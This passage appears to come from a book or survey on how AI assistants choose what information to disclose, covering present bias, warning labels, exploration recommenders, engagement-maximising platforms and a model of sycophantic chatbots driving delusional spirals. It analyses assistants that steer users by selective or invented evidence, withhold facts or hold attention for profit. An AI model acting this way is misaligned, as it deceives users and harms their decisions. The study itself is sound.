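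The most direct test would be to randomly give some users the filtered version and others the full record, then compare how their decisions turn out. A rise in enrolments wouldn't be enough to judge the filter, because it might be helping people notice courses that suit them. The evaluator would have to ask users months later whether they were glad of their choice, and record how long they spent on it, since the exam filter looks good only if the student's effort is ignored. Such a test has to be large, so developers or outside evaluators would have to run it on users' behalf. Agarwal and colleagues needed about 2,000 people for their second stage, which they designed to detect differences of 1.4 percentage points.

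## Withholding information from people with present bias

The guarantee that information cannot hurt a receiver also assumes that she will later act on the preferences she now uses to judge the outcome, but people often don't. Someone may resolve on Monday not to drink at Friday's party, drink anyway and regret it on Saturday. Economists explain such reversals by present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now relative to everything later.

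The usual formula has two parameters. If uₜ is her payoff in period t, then in period t she maximises

uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

The discount factor δ measures ordinary patience and reduces the weight she gives an event by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The bias parameter β reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion relative to the present. Her plans are consistent over time if β is 1, but if it is below 1, her ranking of two future events can flip when the earlier one arrives. Suppose δ is 1 and β is 1/2. On Monday she gives Friday's pleasure and Saturday's harm equal weight, because both lie in the future. On Friday she gives the pleasure full weight and the harm half. If she foresees this on Monday, she may want to know less when Friday comes.

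### A warning for one evening

In a simplified example, a user's only choice is whether to drink at the party. Drinking is worth 1 to her at the time. The later harm depends on how alcohol interacts with her medication, and is 0.2, 1.5 or 3 with equal probability. Her assistant can find out which from her medical records. On Friday she gives the harm half its weight, so she drinks if she expects it to be below 2.

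| Policy | When she drinks | Value judged on Monday | Value judged on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Always | −0.57 | 0.22 |
| Full disclosure | Harm is 0.2 or 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Same warning for 1.5 and 3 | Harm is 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

If she is told nothing, she expects a harm of 1.57 and drinks. Under full disclosure, she stays sober only when the harm is 3. From the warning, she learns that the harm is either 1.5 or 3, which averages 2.25, so she stays sober in both cases. Judged on Monday, this is the best possible result, because she drinks only when the pleasure exceeds the harm.

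The assistant doesn't need commitment to give this warning, because whatever it finds, it should send the message that leads to the choice she wants on Monday. Exact figures would be less credible if she couldn't check them, since an assistant that found a harm of 1.5 would do better to report 3.

### Choosing not to know

Suppose the user has already ruled out a harm of 0.2. If she learns nothing more, she stays sober and gets 0. If she learns the exact harm, she drinks when it is 1.5, which is worth −0.25 on average when judged on Monday. So she would turn down the information even if it were free.

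In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) analysed this kind of choice for a person who consumes repeatedly and can learn about the future harm for free. She can't commit to what she will consume or learn later. They show that she may stop learning before she knows the truth, because her later selves will also know anything she finds out today. For example, a non-smoker who thinks smoking is extremely dangerous may avoid the exact statistics in case the risk is low enough to tempt her. They also prove that all of the person's selves are better off in the equilibria with incomplete learning than in the one where she learns everything.

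Such ignorance can leave people with mistaken beliefs. Brocas and Carrillo (2000) note in a review that, in theory, it systematically biases how people perceive their payoffs. Someone whose early evidence exaggerated a danger has no reason to keep looking, so she may never correct the error.

Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, distinguish between not wanting to know something and not wanting to use it. A reader who avoids the last page of a murder mystery doesn't want to know. The user with the medication doesn't mind knowing the figure, but she doesn't trust how she will use it on Friday. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, study a related case, where people with weak willpower protect their confidence because it keeps them motivated. They find that positive thinking can improve welfare but also be self-defeating.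 An assistant that marks a beginner's essays faces much the same problem.

### The best warning when risk varies by degrees

A person who avoids information herself can usually only choose whether to look, whereas an assistant can choose which cases to group together. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) works out the best grouping. In its model, a person can consume at date 0 and again at date 1. Each time she consumes, she gains 1 immediately and, with probability θ, suffers a harm of size C two periods later. The sender, here the assistant, knows θ, but she knows only its distribution. She understands her own present bias and updates by Bayes' rule.

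At either date she consumes if her estimate of θ is below

tₐ = 1 / (βδ²C).

At date 0, however, she would rather consume at both dates than at neither only if θ is below

tₕ = tₐ(1 + βδ) / (1 + δ),

which is lower than tₐ whenever β is below 1. If her estimate is between tₕ and tₐ, she consumes twice although she would prefer to abstain twice. Mariotti and colleagues call this harmful consumption. What she would like best is to consume today and stop tomorrow, but tomorrow she will reason in the same way.

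A warning works only if the people who receive it have a high enough average risk:

E[θ | warned] ≥ tₐ.

This is the credibility constraint, a form of the obedience constraint. Mariotti and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the sender is to warn everyone whose risk is above some cutoff. Replacing any policy with a cutoff that keeps the same share of people consuming shifts consumption to the people with the lowest risks, whom it harms least. It also raises the average risk of those who get the warning, which makes the warning more convincing.

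Ideally the cutoff is tₕ, so that nobody consumes harmfully. If a warning to everyone above tₕ wouldn't be credible, the sender must raise the cutoff to t_c, the point at which

E[θ | θ ≥ t_c] = tₐ.

Suppose β is 1/2, δ is 1 and C is 3, so that tₕ is 0.5 and tₐ is about 0.67. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, people with risks above 0.5 have an average risk of 0.75. This is above tₐ, so a warning to all of them is credible. Judged at date 0, silence is worth 0 to the average person, full disclosure is worth 0.33 and the warning is worth 0.38.

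Full disclosure does worse in a riskier population. If risks are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, the average risk is 0.7, so everyone abstains under silence, which is still worth 0. Full disclosure is worth −0.04, because people with risks between 0.5 and 0.67 learn that their risk is low enough to be tempting. The warning is worth 0.025, because it leads only people with risks below 0.5 to consume, and they gain from consuming.

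### Stronger bias and the people who get no warning

The next table keeps the same δ and C, spreads risks evenly between 0 and 1 and varies the bias.

| β | Abstaining is better above (tₕ) | Best warning starts at | Harmful consumption with the warning | Harmful consumption with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 26% | 31% |

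When β is 0.4, people with risks between 0.58 and 0.67 would be better off abstaining, and at date 0 they would welcome a warning strong enough to make them abstain. The sender can't give them one, because including them would lower the warned group's average risk below the 0.83 needed to persuade anyone, and the whole group would ignore the warning. Mariotti and colleagues suggest that this may be why alcohol warnings work best when they target a very vulnerable group, such as pregnant women, although many other people should also drink less.

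The assistant now has to commit in advance to a rule for when it warns the user. Without that commitment, an assistant that found a risk of 0.6 would have a reason to warn her, since a single extra warning would help her. But if she expected it to give such extra warnings, she would stop heeding its warnings.

A stronger bias always raises the cutoff, so fewer people get a warning. It doesn't always increase harmful consumption, because tₕ rises too. The person who judges the policy at date 0 is herself biased, and she accepts more risk as her bias grows. In the table, harmful consumption increases with bias, and Mariotti and colleagues prove that this holds for a class of distributions in which very high risks aren't too rare. When very high risks are rare, slightly strengthening an already severe bias can reduce harmful consumption.

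### One label for a mixed population

People with different amounts of self-control see the same label on a packet. Mariotti and colleagues consider two such groups that the sender can't tell apart and show that a traffic-light label is often best. Green lets both groups consume, yellow persuades only the group with more self-control to abstain, and red persuades both groups to abstain.

Suppose one group has a β of 0.4 and the other a β of 0.8, with risks again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Labelling products green below a risk of 0.375, yellow from there to 0.67 and red above that gives each group the same result as its own ideal warning. This works because yellow-labelled products have an average risk of 0.52, and the group with more self-control abstains once the average risk reaches 0.42.

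If that group's β were 0.5, it would take an average risk of 0.67 to persuade it, so a yellow label on risks between 0.5 and 0.67 would not work. In this example, one label can give both groups their ideal warnings only if the second group's β is at least 0.6. If its β is lower, the groups are more alike and the sender has to balance their interests, with the best compromise depending partly on the size of each group. That compromise may put yellow labels on both middling and extreme risks, so the colours no longer have their obvious meaning. If self-control varies continuously and its distribution is well behaved, the best policy discloses lower risks exactly and puts a single red warning on all higher risks.

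An assistant that talks to one user at a time can avoid these compromises if it knows how much self-control she has.

### The consumer, the health authority and the lobbyist

Mariotti and colleagues also ask which cutoff other senders would choose. In their model, a health authority wants as few people as possible to consume, however much they would enjoy it, and a lobbyist wants as many as possible to. Both still do best with a cutoff, but each sets it as far in its own favor as credibility allows. For the lobbyist, the average risk among people who get no warning can be at most tₐ, because above that they would abstain too.

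In the riskier population, with risks between 0.4 and 1 and a β of 1/2, the three senders choose as follows:

| Sender's aim | Warns people with risks above | Share who consume | Average payoff judged at date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least consumption (health authority) | 0.40, so everyone | 0% | 0 |
| Consumer's payoff at date 0 | 0.50 | 17% | 0.025 |
| Most consumption (lobbyist) | 0.93 | 89% | −0.44 |

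Nobody in this population would consume without the lobbyist's label. People who don't get its warning learn that their risk is below 0.93, which lowers their estimate from 0.7 to 0.67, just enough for them to give in. The label looks responsible because every warning is true and goes to the people in the greatest danger. An observer who overlooks self-control problems will assume that everyone else has weighed the risk and decided that consuming is worth it.

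A time-consistent receiver would never do worse under such a policy than with no information. This guarantee fails under present bias, so an assistant with a stake in consumption can leave users worse off than if it had told them nothing.

An evaluator can't infer the sender's motive from the shape of the policy, because the consumer's ideal policy may also warn only a small group at high risk. When bias is strong enough to make some harmful consumption unavoidable, a health authority and a sender acting for the consumer would choose the same cutoff, since both want to warn as many people as will heed the warning. A better test is to compare consumption with and without the label among the people it doesn't warn. If the label leads them to consume more, the evaluator should ask whether they are glad of that.

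### Whose judgement counts

These results measure a person's welfare by their earlier self's judgement. Mariotti and colleagues call this a liberal perspective because the standard is the person's own, not a health authority's.

There is a good case for it. On Monday the user weighs Friday's pleasure against Saturday's harm without being tempted by a drink in front of her, much as she would when advising a friend. The harm also falls on a later self who has no say on Friday. In Carrillo and Mariotti's setting, the selves don't conflict, because every self does better with some ignorance than with complete learning.

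A conflict arises at the party because, judged on Friday, full disclosure is worth 0.38 and the warning only 0.30. When the harm is 1.5, the warning keeps her from an evening that she would have chosen on Friday knowing the consequences. That preference is also her own, and the formula shows only that she weighs the harm differently on different days, not that her Friday preference is a mistake. People who plan in a calm moment can undervalue pleasures they aren't feeling, and some resolutions are too strict. If a user is still working out what she wants, a broken plan may be a sign that it didn't suit her. An assistant that sees only the plan and the lapse can't easily tell a plan that didn't suit her from present bias.

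The earlier self isn't a neutral judge in the full model either, because she too is tempted at date 0. With risks between 0 and 1 and a β of 1/2, her ideal cutoff is 0.5. A sender that ignored present bias when judging her welfare would set the cutoff at 0.33, which is just credible. The date-1 self, thinking only of that day's consumption, would choose 0.67, which is also where people stop consuming under full disclosure. What the assistant tells people with a risk between 0.33 and 0.67 therefore depends on whose judgement counts.

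Even if everyone agreed that the earlier self should decide, the assistant would have to know how biased the user is. In the party example, the warning improves on full disclosure only if she gives later harm a weight between 0.44 and 0.67. Above 0.67, full disclosure keeps her sober whenever the harm exceeds the pleasure. Below 0.44, she ignores the warning and always drinks. A small overestimate of her self-control can therefore make withholding the figure harmful. If the assistant thinks the weight is 0.5 but it is really 0.4, she gets −0.57, the same as under silence, whereas full disclosure would have given her 0.10.

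She may not know her own bias well enough to help the assistant. *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) shows that a rational person who is only partly aware of her temptations may never become fully aware of them, even though she learns from experience. One likely reason is that someone who always avoids temptation never finds out whether she would have resisted it. Mariotti and colleagues suggest identifying harmful consumption by asking people whether they would rather always consume or always abstain. An assistant could ask this too, but it couldn't learn from the answer how strong a warning she needs.

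### Consent given in advance

The user could settle part of the dispute by deciding for herself. On Monday, she might ask the assistant to tell her on Friday only whether to avoid alcohol, not the figure. The assistant can explain the arrangement in full, because the warning still works if she knows exactly which cases it groups together.

If she gets the warning on Friday, she will change her mind and ask for the exact figure, because it has an even chance of being 1.5, in which case drinking would be worth 0.25 to her at that moment. The arrangement works only if the assistant refuses, and refusing a direct request about her own health is much harder to justify than not volunteering a number. The assistant could promise to give her the figure on Saturday morning. That would be enough for a single party but not for a habit, because she would know the figure before the next party. She may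 also need it for another decision, such as whether to ask her doctor about a different medicine, and her consent to withholding it shouldn't stop the assistant from disclosing it for that purpose.

There is some evidence that people want to restrict what they will learn. In *Information and Temptation* (2023), an experiment on curiosity, people who were willing to pay more for commitment devices found it harder to turn down information a day later, as measured by how long they deliberated. They seem to have foreseen the temptation. But they were tempted to look at the information, whereas the person at the party is tempted to drink after seeing it.

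People also avoid information for the opposite reason, to give themselves an excuse to indulge. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58 per cent of subjects chose to ignore free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. A user who asks her assistant not to mention calories may want help with her diet or permission to forget about it, and the assistant can't tell which from the request alone.

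Evidence on other kinds of commitment suggests that people's agreement in advance is weak evidence that a commitment helps them. *Who Chooses Commitment?* studied contracts that commit people to a level of gym attendance. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, and taking a contract had little to do with how inconsistent people's preferences were over time. Telling people about time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. The paper's estimates imply that offering the contracts made consumers worse off. *When Commitment Fails* finds that people frequently choose the wrong contract and argues that this can harm them, especially when they misjudge their own inconsistency.

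These contracts covered behaviour, but a user who agrees to a filter on information can make the same mistakes. An assistant could check her consent by asking, on another calm day, whether she would also accept the opposite arrangement. If she agrees to both, the assistant has little reason to hold her to either, and it should probably give her the figure when she asks.

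## Choosing evidence for a person who learns over time

Most of the models so far involve one message and one decision. But someone who consults an assistant for years gets better at using evidence, and the evidence she can use next year depends partly on what the assistant shows her now. An assistant that always chose the best evidence for today's decision might leave her no better at making the next one.

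### Familiar facts and better ones

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study an algorithm that picks which facts a person sees before each of a long series of predictions. The algorithm and the person both want accurate predictions. The true outcome is a weighted sum of independent facts, with weight aᵢ on fact i, but she gives that fact a weight of hᵢ. If the facts are put on a common scale, leaving out fact i adds aᵢ² to her expected squared error, and showing it adds (aᵢ − hᵢ)². The value of showing it is therefore

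aᵢ² − (aᵢ − hᵢ)².

This is negative if she gives the fact more than twice its proper weight, or if she thinks it points the wrong way. In their example, a doctor who estimates a patient's risk can order three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Value of showing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |

For a single patient, the doctor's expected error is lowest when the algorithm leaves out test 1, even though that test is the most informative. Her expected error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if she sees all three results. But suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If she always sees all three results, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and 0 for everyone after. If she never sees test 1, her error stays near 0.09. By the third patient, her total error is lower if she has seen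 all the results.

Product designers face the same choice. Noti and colleagues point out that many weather apps display humidity, which people know how to read, although the dew point better predicts how uncomfortable they will feel.

### Patience and the speed of learning

Noti and colleagues prove that some optimal plan shows the same set of facts in every round, so the algorithm never needs a more complicated plan, such as starting with easy facts and moving on to harder ones. They assume that her squared error about a fact's weight shrinks each time she uses the fact, by the same proportions for every fact, and eventually vanishes. If teaching her an unfamiliar fact will be worthwhile next month, it is already worthwhile now, since waiting teaches her nothing about it. Once she starts using the fact, showing it becomes more worthwhile each round because her error keeps shrinking.

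A toy case shows what the choice depends on. Each round, the assistant can show a user one fact about a course. A familiar fact, such as its star rating, is worth 3 to her every time. An unfamiliar one, such as how the course is assessed, is worth 1 for the first two rounds, while she learns how much it matters to her, and 5 from then on. If the assistant discounts each further round by a factor δ, the totals are

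familiar: 3 / (1 − δ)

unfamiliar: 1 + δ + 5δ² / (1 − δ) = (1 + 4δ²) / (1 − δ).

Teaching wins when 1 + 4δ² is above 3, which means that δ must be above about 0.71. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that she comes back for another round. On that reading, teaching is worthwhile if she will use the assistant about three and a half times or more on average. A slower learner has to stay longer:

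| Rounds she needs to learn | Teaching wins if δ is above | Average number of rounds this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.7 |

Noti and colleagues prove both patterns in general. A more patient algorithm never chooses a less informative set of facts, and above some level of patience it chooses the most informative set it can. The algorithm also shows a faster learner facts that are at least as informative as those it shows a slower one.

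In the model, whoever deploys the algorithm sets its discount factor, which may differ from the user's. Suppose hers is 0.9, but the developer scores the assistant on how well she decides in the current session. The assistant then shows her star ratings in every round. Measured with her own discount factor, she averages 3 a round when she could have averaged 4.24. This is steering, even though every fact she sees is true and useful and the developer may never have intended to steer her.

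The algorithm also requires the true weights, her current weights and her speed of learning. Errors in these inputs do limited harm, because they change the algorithm's choice only when two facts are close in value, and then the worse fact is almost as good. Misjudging her speed of learning matters most when she starts far from the truth. The assumption about the true weights is harder to accept in matters of taste, where it means that the assistant knows better than she does what will turn out to matter to her. The advice against starting with easy facts relies on the facts being independent, and would probably fail where understanding one fact helps her understand another.

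### Persuading users to try something new

Users also learn which options are good, but only if somebody tries them, and people usually prefer to leave this to others. In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) ask what a recommender should disclose if it aims to benefit all its users and each of them cares only about her own choice. In their model, users arrive one at a time, know their place in line and choose once between two options. Only the recommender sees how earlier choices turned out.

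Suppose there are two evening classes. Class A is worth either 2 or 6 to everybody, with equal probability. Class B is worth 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The averages are 4 and 3, so the first user chooses A. If the assistant reports what the first user found, the second user tries B only if A was worth 2. If A was worth 6, nobody ever tries B, although it has a 0.3 chance of being worth 10.

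The assistant can get more people to try B by saying less. It recommends B to the second user whenever A was worth 2, and one time in three when A was worth 6. On average, she gains 1 by switching in the first case and loses 3 in the second. Her expected gain from following the recommendation, 0.5 × 1, equals her expected loss, 0.5 × 1/3 × 3, so she is just willing to follow it.

The third user has a better reason to comply, because the assistant may already know that B is good. This is the obedience condition that Kremer and colleagues derive for each later user. Let R₁ and R₂ be the values of the two options, and μ₂ the average value of the second option before anyone has tried it. She follows a recommendation to take the second option if

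E[R₂ − R₁; already tried and better] ≥ E[R₁ − μ₂; she is the first to try it],

where each side counts only the cases named after the semicolon, weighted by their probability. In the example, the left side is 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.4. If the assistant sends her to B in every case where nobody has tried it, the right side is 1/3 × 3 = 1. So it can do that, and from the fourth user onwards it always knows which class is better.

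| User | Silence | Full disclosure | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Third | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Fourth and later | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

Kremer and colleagues show that the number of users who have to explore stays below a fixed limit, however many users there are. As the number of users grows, the average loss compared with ordering people to explore falls to zero. The method fails if the first option can never turn out worse than the second option's average, because users would then know that nobody has had a reason to try the second.

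Real experiences are noisier than this, and one visit is not enough to know how good a class is. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, handles that case with a technique called hidden persuasion. The recommender usually suggests whatever looks best on its evidence, and occasionally suggests an option it wants to learn about. Users can't tell which kind of suggestion they are getting, and they follow it as long as the second kind is rare enough. Slivkins also proves that with two options, full disclosure and payoffs between 0 and 1, the chance that nobody ever tries the option with the lower prior average is at least the difference between the two prior averages.

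Other work extends the model to more realistic groups of users. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) allows several users to act at once and affect each other's payoffs. In *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019) study users with different tastes, where the recommender wants to learn what is best for each type. They find that the recommender may be unable to get some types to try some options, however long it has.

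### Who pays for the exploration

In the table, the second and third users lose 0.5 and 0.8 compared with full disclosure, and each later user gains 0.6. The total gain exceeds the total loss once there are at least six users. The assistant is still steering the second and third users, even though this benefits other users and not its developer. Kremer and colleagues report that the navigation app Waze does something similar. Its co-founder acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about it.

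The conflict disappears if users don't know their place in line. Each is then as likely to be a later user as an early one, so she wants what is best for the average user, which is also the recommender's goal. A developer could therefore run such a system fairly by telling everyone that some recommendations are experiments and spreading the experiments so that no group of users always goes first. Users in the model already know the policy, so announcing it doesn't weaken the method. Kremer and colleagues argue that a recommender that also has money to spend should spend all of it on persuading the second user.

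The case is different when one person makes all the choices. Someone who has been to class A remembers what it was like, so the assistant can withhold only what other people found. It also has much less reason to withhold anything, because she benefits from her own exploration. If A was worth 6, trying B once lowers her expected payoff by 3. There is a 0.3 chance that B is better by 4, which is worth 1.2 on average each time she chooses again. If she has three or more choices left after that, she gains by trying B, and the assistant can explain this to her. A user who is still finding out what she likes is often in this position. An assistant that hides evidence to get her to explore is therefore more likely to be collecting data for others than helping her, unless she has present bias.

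### An assistant paid for her time

Noti and colleagues' algorithm and Kremer and colleagues' recommender are both designed to help people choose well. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) study a different sender, a platform that profits from a user's attention regardless of what she decides. The platform knows her preferences and controls everything she sees. She is a sophisticated receiver who can stop at any time, gives up something for each moment she stays, and can take in information only so fast.

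The main result is that she ends up no better off than if the platform had told her nothing. The platform gives her valuable information, but makes her spend so long getting it that the lost time cancels the benefit.

Their basic example fits the course problem. Suppose a user starts at even odds. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, and each unit of time costs 2. She can take in one unit of information per unit of time, measured by the fall in entropy. Solving the model gives:

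| Who chooses the information | Probability that she decides correctly | Average time | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| The platform | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0 |

The platform keeps her almost four times as long and leaves her much more certain. Her extra certainty is justified, unlike the certainty produced by the belief spirals that can develop in repeated chats. As with the teacher's exam filter, an evaluator who ignored her time would therefore prefer the platform's policy.

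If she could absorb any amount of information at once, the platform would use an even cruder policy of making her wait for an answer it already knew and then revealing it completely. In the example, she would wait 0.5 units of time on average, and her loss from waiting would equal the answer's entire value to her, which is 1. An assistant that gave her the answer immediately would leave her with the full 1.

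What she learns depends on which kinds of attention the platform profits from. If it earns the same from all attention, as when it shows advertisements in proportion to content, she gets only information relevant to her decision, but more than she wants. Hébert and Zhong call this "narrow but deep". If the platform profits only from content that is irrelevant to her decision, she gets exactly the relevant information she would have chosen for herself, mixed with enough irrelevant material that the effort of taking it in cancels the benefit. Both results assume that the relevant and irrelevant facts are independent and that entropy measures the effort of taking them in.

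The same model describes a teacher whose students care only about passing a test. A teacher who values all learning gets them to learn more of the tested material than they would choose to, and one who values only untested material gives them just enough test preparation to keep them attending. Many people would approve of both teachers, judging them by whether the extra learning is good for the students later, which the model leaves out.

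### Rare messages and the role of commitment

The platform can hold her attention by sending rare but decisive messages. Each moment has the same small chance of bringing a message that settles her decision, and until one arrives she learns nothing. Waiting therefore always looks as worthwhile as it did at the start, so she will keep waiting if she was willing to start.

Gradual information would let her keep some of the gain. Hébert and Zhong consider a platform that can change her beliefs only in small steps. With two possible states, the best such policy for the platform is also the one she would choose herself. She would leave as soon as she was as certain as she wanted to be, and the platform couldn't move her beliefs past that point all at once. Requiring assistants to report partial findings as they come in might therefore protect users better than a rule about accuracy. With more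 than two states, this result doesn't always hold, because the platform can use gradual information to lead her towards other questions.

Commitment matters much less here than it did for the course assistant, which lost all its influence without it. Hébert and Zhong prove that a platform that can revise its plan at any time earns as much as one that can't. The lack of commitment restricts only the timing of the information, because a credible policy has to keep her expected gain from continuing at zero throughout. She would leave if she became more certain before the decisive message came, since she would expect too little from staying, and if she became less certain, she would gain from staying and the platform would change its plan to take that gain. A promise not to retrain the assistant would therefore not help her if the original policy was designed to maximise engagement.

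### Do people learn from AI advice?

In the model of Noti, Donahue and colleagues, people learn simply by using a fact often enough. An earlier experiment had more mixed results. For *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), Noti and Chen asked 1,096 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person estimated the risk in 50 real cases, each time before seeing any advice. An algorithm could then show its own estimate, which the person could adopt or ignore.

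Noti and Chen had reason to think that constant advice might do harm. In data from an earlier experiment, people's own first estimates were better than the algorithm's 36 per cent of the time, and seeing the algorithm's estimate made almost a third of those better estimates worse. They therefore trained a second model to decide when to give advice, based on the case and the person's first estimate. It advised people about 37 per cent of the time.

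| When people got advice | Score of final estimates | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52% |
| Always | 0.770 | 58% |
| At random | 0.755 | 57% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 62% |
| Whenever the algorithm was in fact closer | 0.825 | 61% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice beat constant advice, and the last row shows how much more a better model of when to give advice could add. People also took advice more seriously when they got less of it, adopting the exact recommendation 74 per cent of the time when advice was selective and 31 per cent when it was constant. The design can't show how much of this gap came from scarcity alone.

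The last column suggests that people learned something, since everyone had the same information when making a first estimate. First estimates kept improving relative to the algorithm's during the session only in the two groups with well-timed advice. The selective model then gave less advice. A developer paid for each consultation would have little reason to build a model that does this.

But much of what people learned was to agree with the algorithm. Its estimates were the only feedback they got, and a first estimate that matched the algorithm's counted as "at least as accurate". First estimates improved only weakly when measured against what the defendants actually did. People without advice estimated a risk of zero 10.5 per cent of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never estimated zero, and constant advice led people to almost stop doing so too.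 People who got selective advice still chose zero 11 per cent of the time.

The participants were not judges, and each took part in a single session, so the experiment is weak evidence about years of use. But it suggests that an assistant should ask for the user's own view first and let her see how her choices turn out, because otherwise she may learn the assistant's habits instead of the facts.

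That risk is probably greater for preferences, where she has no court record to check against. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people systematically overestimated how closely a generative AI's choices matched their own preferences across a range of economic decisions. Noti, Donahue and colleagues cite this result and suggest that people may therefore tend to follow such choices and learn from them. A user who isn't yet sure what she likes could easily take the assistant's choice as evidence of her own taste.

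## People who misjudge how evidence was selected or framed

No disclosure policy leaves a Bayesian receiver worse off than telling her nothing would, provided she knows which policy produced the evidence. If she is wrong about the policy, an assistant can lower her payoff even when everything it tells her is true. People who take a shortlist at face value make this mistake, as do people who are too trusting when an assistant leaves something out, and the mistake can grow over a long conversation.

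Suppose the assistant that earns only from enrolments finds two new reviews of the course each day and shows the user one. Each review is favourable with probability 3/5 if the course suits her and 2/5 if it doesn't. The assistant shows a favourable review whenever it has one. A sophisticated user allows for this, while a naive one assumes that the assistant picks at random. Both initially put the probability that the course suits them at 0.3.

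| | After a favourable review | After an unfavourable review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated user | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Naive user | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The assistant has a favourable review to show on 70 per cent of days. The sophisticated user's average belief stays at her prior, as Bayes plausibility requires, but the naive user's average belief keeps rising. Even if the course doesn't suit the naive user, 64 per cent of the reviews she sees are favourable. She expects 40 per cent from an unsuitable course and 60 per cent from a suitable one, so after enough days she becomes almost certain that the course suits her. Naive users then enrol whether or not the course suits them and average 0.3, compared with 0.7 if the assistant had shown them nothing. A sophisticated user expects 64 per cent from an unsuitable course and 84 per cent from a suitable one, so she eventually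 learns the truth from the same reviews.

### A chatbot that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user thinks. It differs from the course assistant's bias because it favours no particular conclusion. Training on human feedback encourages it, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model it as a way of selecting evidence. A user is unsure about some yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a bot in rounds of four steps:

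1. She states an opinion, drawn at random from her current beliefs. If she gives "safe" a probability of 0.7, she states it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot chooses one claim to report.
4. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

An impartial bot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. A factual sycophant also supports her opinion when it can, but makes only true claims. In each round the bot replies sycophantically with probability π and impartially otherwise. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50 to 70 per cent for leading models, based on earlier measurements.

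They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The user started at even odds, and they counted how often she reached 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. A naive user, who assumes that the bot is impartial, almost never reached that confidence when the bot was impartial. She reached it half the time when the bot was always sycophantic and free to invent claims, because its replies contained no information about the truth. Even a π of 0.1 raised the rate significantly. A bot that invented claims at random, regardless of her opinion, also misled users, but significantly less often.

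Chandra and colleagues show the other rates only in graphs, but for naive users the model is simple enough to solve directly. Each report multiplies her odds by 3/2 or 2/3, so she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. In a conversation of unlimited length, the chance that this ever happens is:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Bot may invent claims | Bot reports only true facts |
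|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

Stopping after 100 rounds lowers these figures somewhat, since some users take longer to get there.

Whether she can recover depends on π. Suppose she is nearly sure of the falsehood and states it in every round. A factual sycophantic reply then supports the truth only if both facts do, which has probability 0.36, so a report supports the truth with probability 0.6(1 − π) + 0.36π. This falls below one half when π exceeds 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If the bot may invent claims, the probability is 0.6(1 − π), which falls below one half when π exceeds 1/6. Above these thresholds, further conversation tends to strengthen her mistaken belief.

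### How much false certainty a correct model allows

A user who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the bot can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood with probability at most 1/99. To see why, take every conversation that brings her to that point, and cut each one off at the moment she gets there. By Bayes' rule, each of them is at least 99 times as likely in a world where the claim is true as in one where it is false. Adding them up gives

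P(she becomes 99% sure | claim false) ≤ P(she becomes 99% sure | claim true) / 99 ≤ 1/99.

The bound holds for any disclosure policy and any length of conversation, even if the bot makes up claims, as long as she knows how it chooses them. If her initial odds in favour of the falsehood are o, the bound is o/99.

The naive user's rate of 0.8 per cent with an impartial bot is just inside the bound, because she correctly assumes that the bot is impartial. The rates of 6 to 50 per cent with sycophantic bots are far outside it. Chandra and colleagues call these users ideal Bayesians, but although the users calculate correctly, their false assumption about the bot makes them vulnerable.

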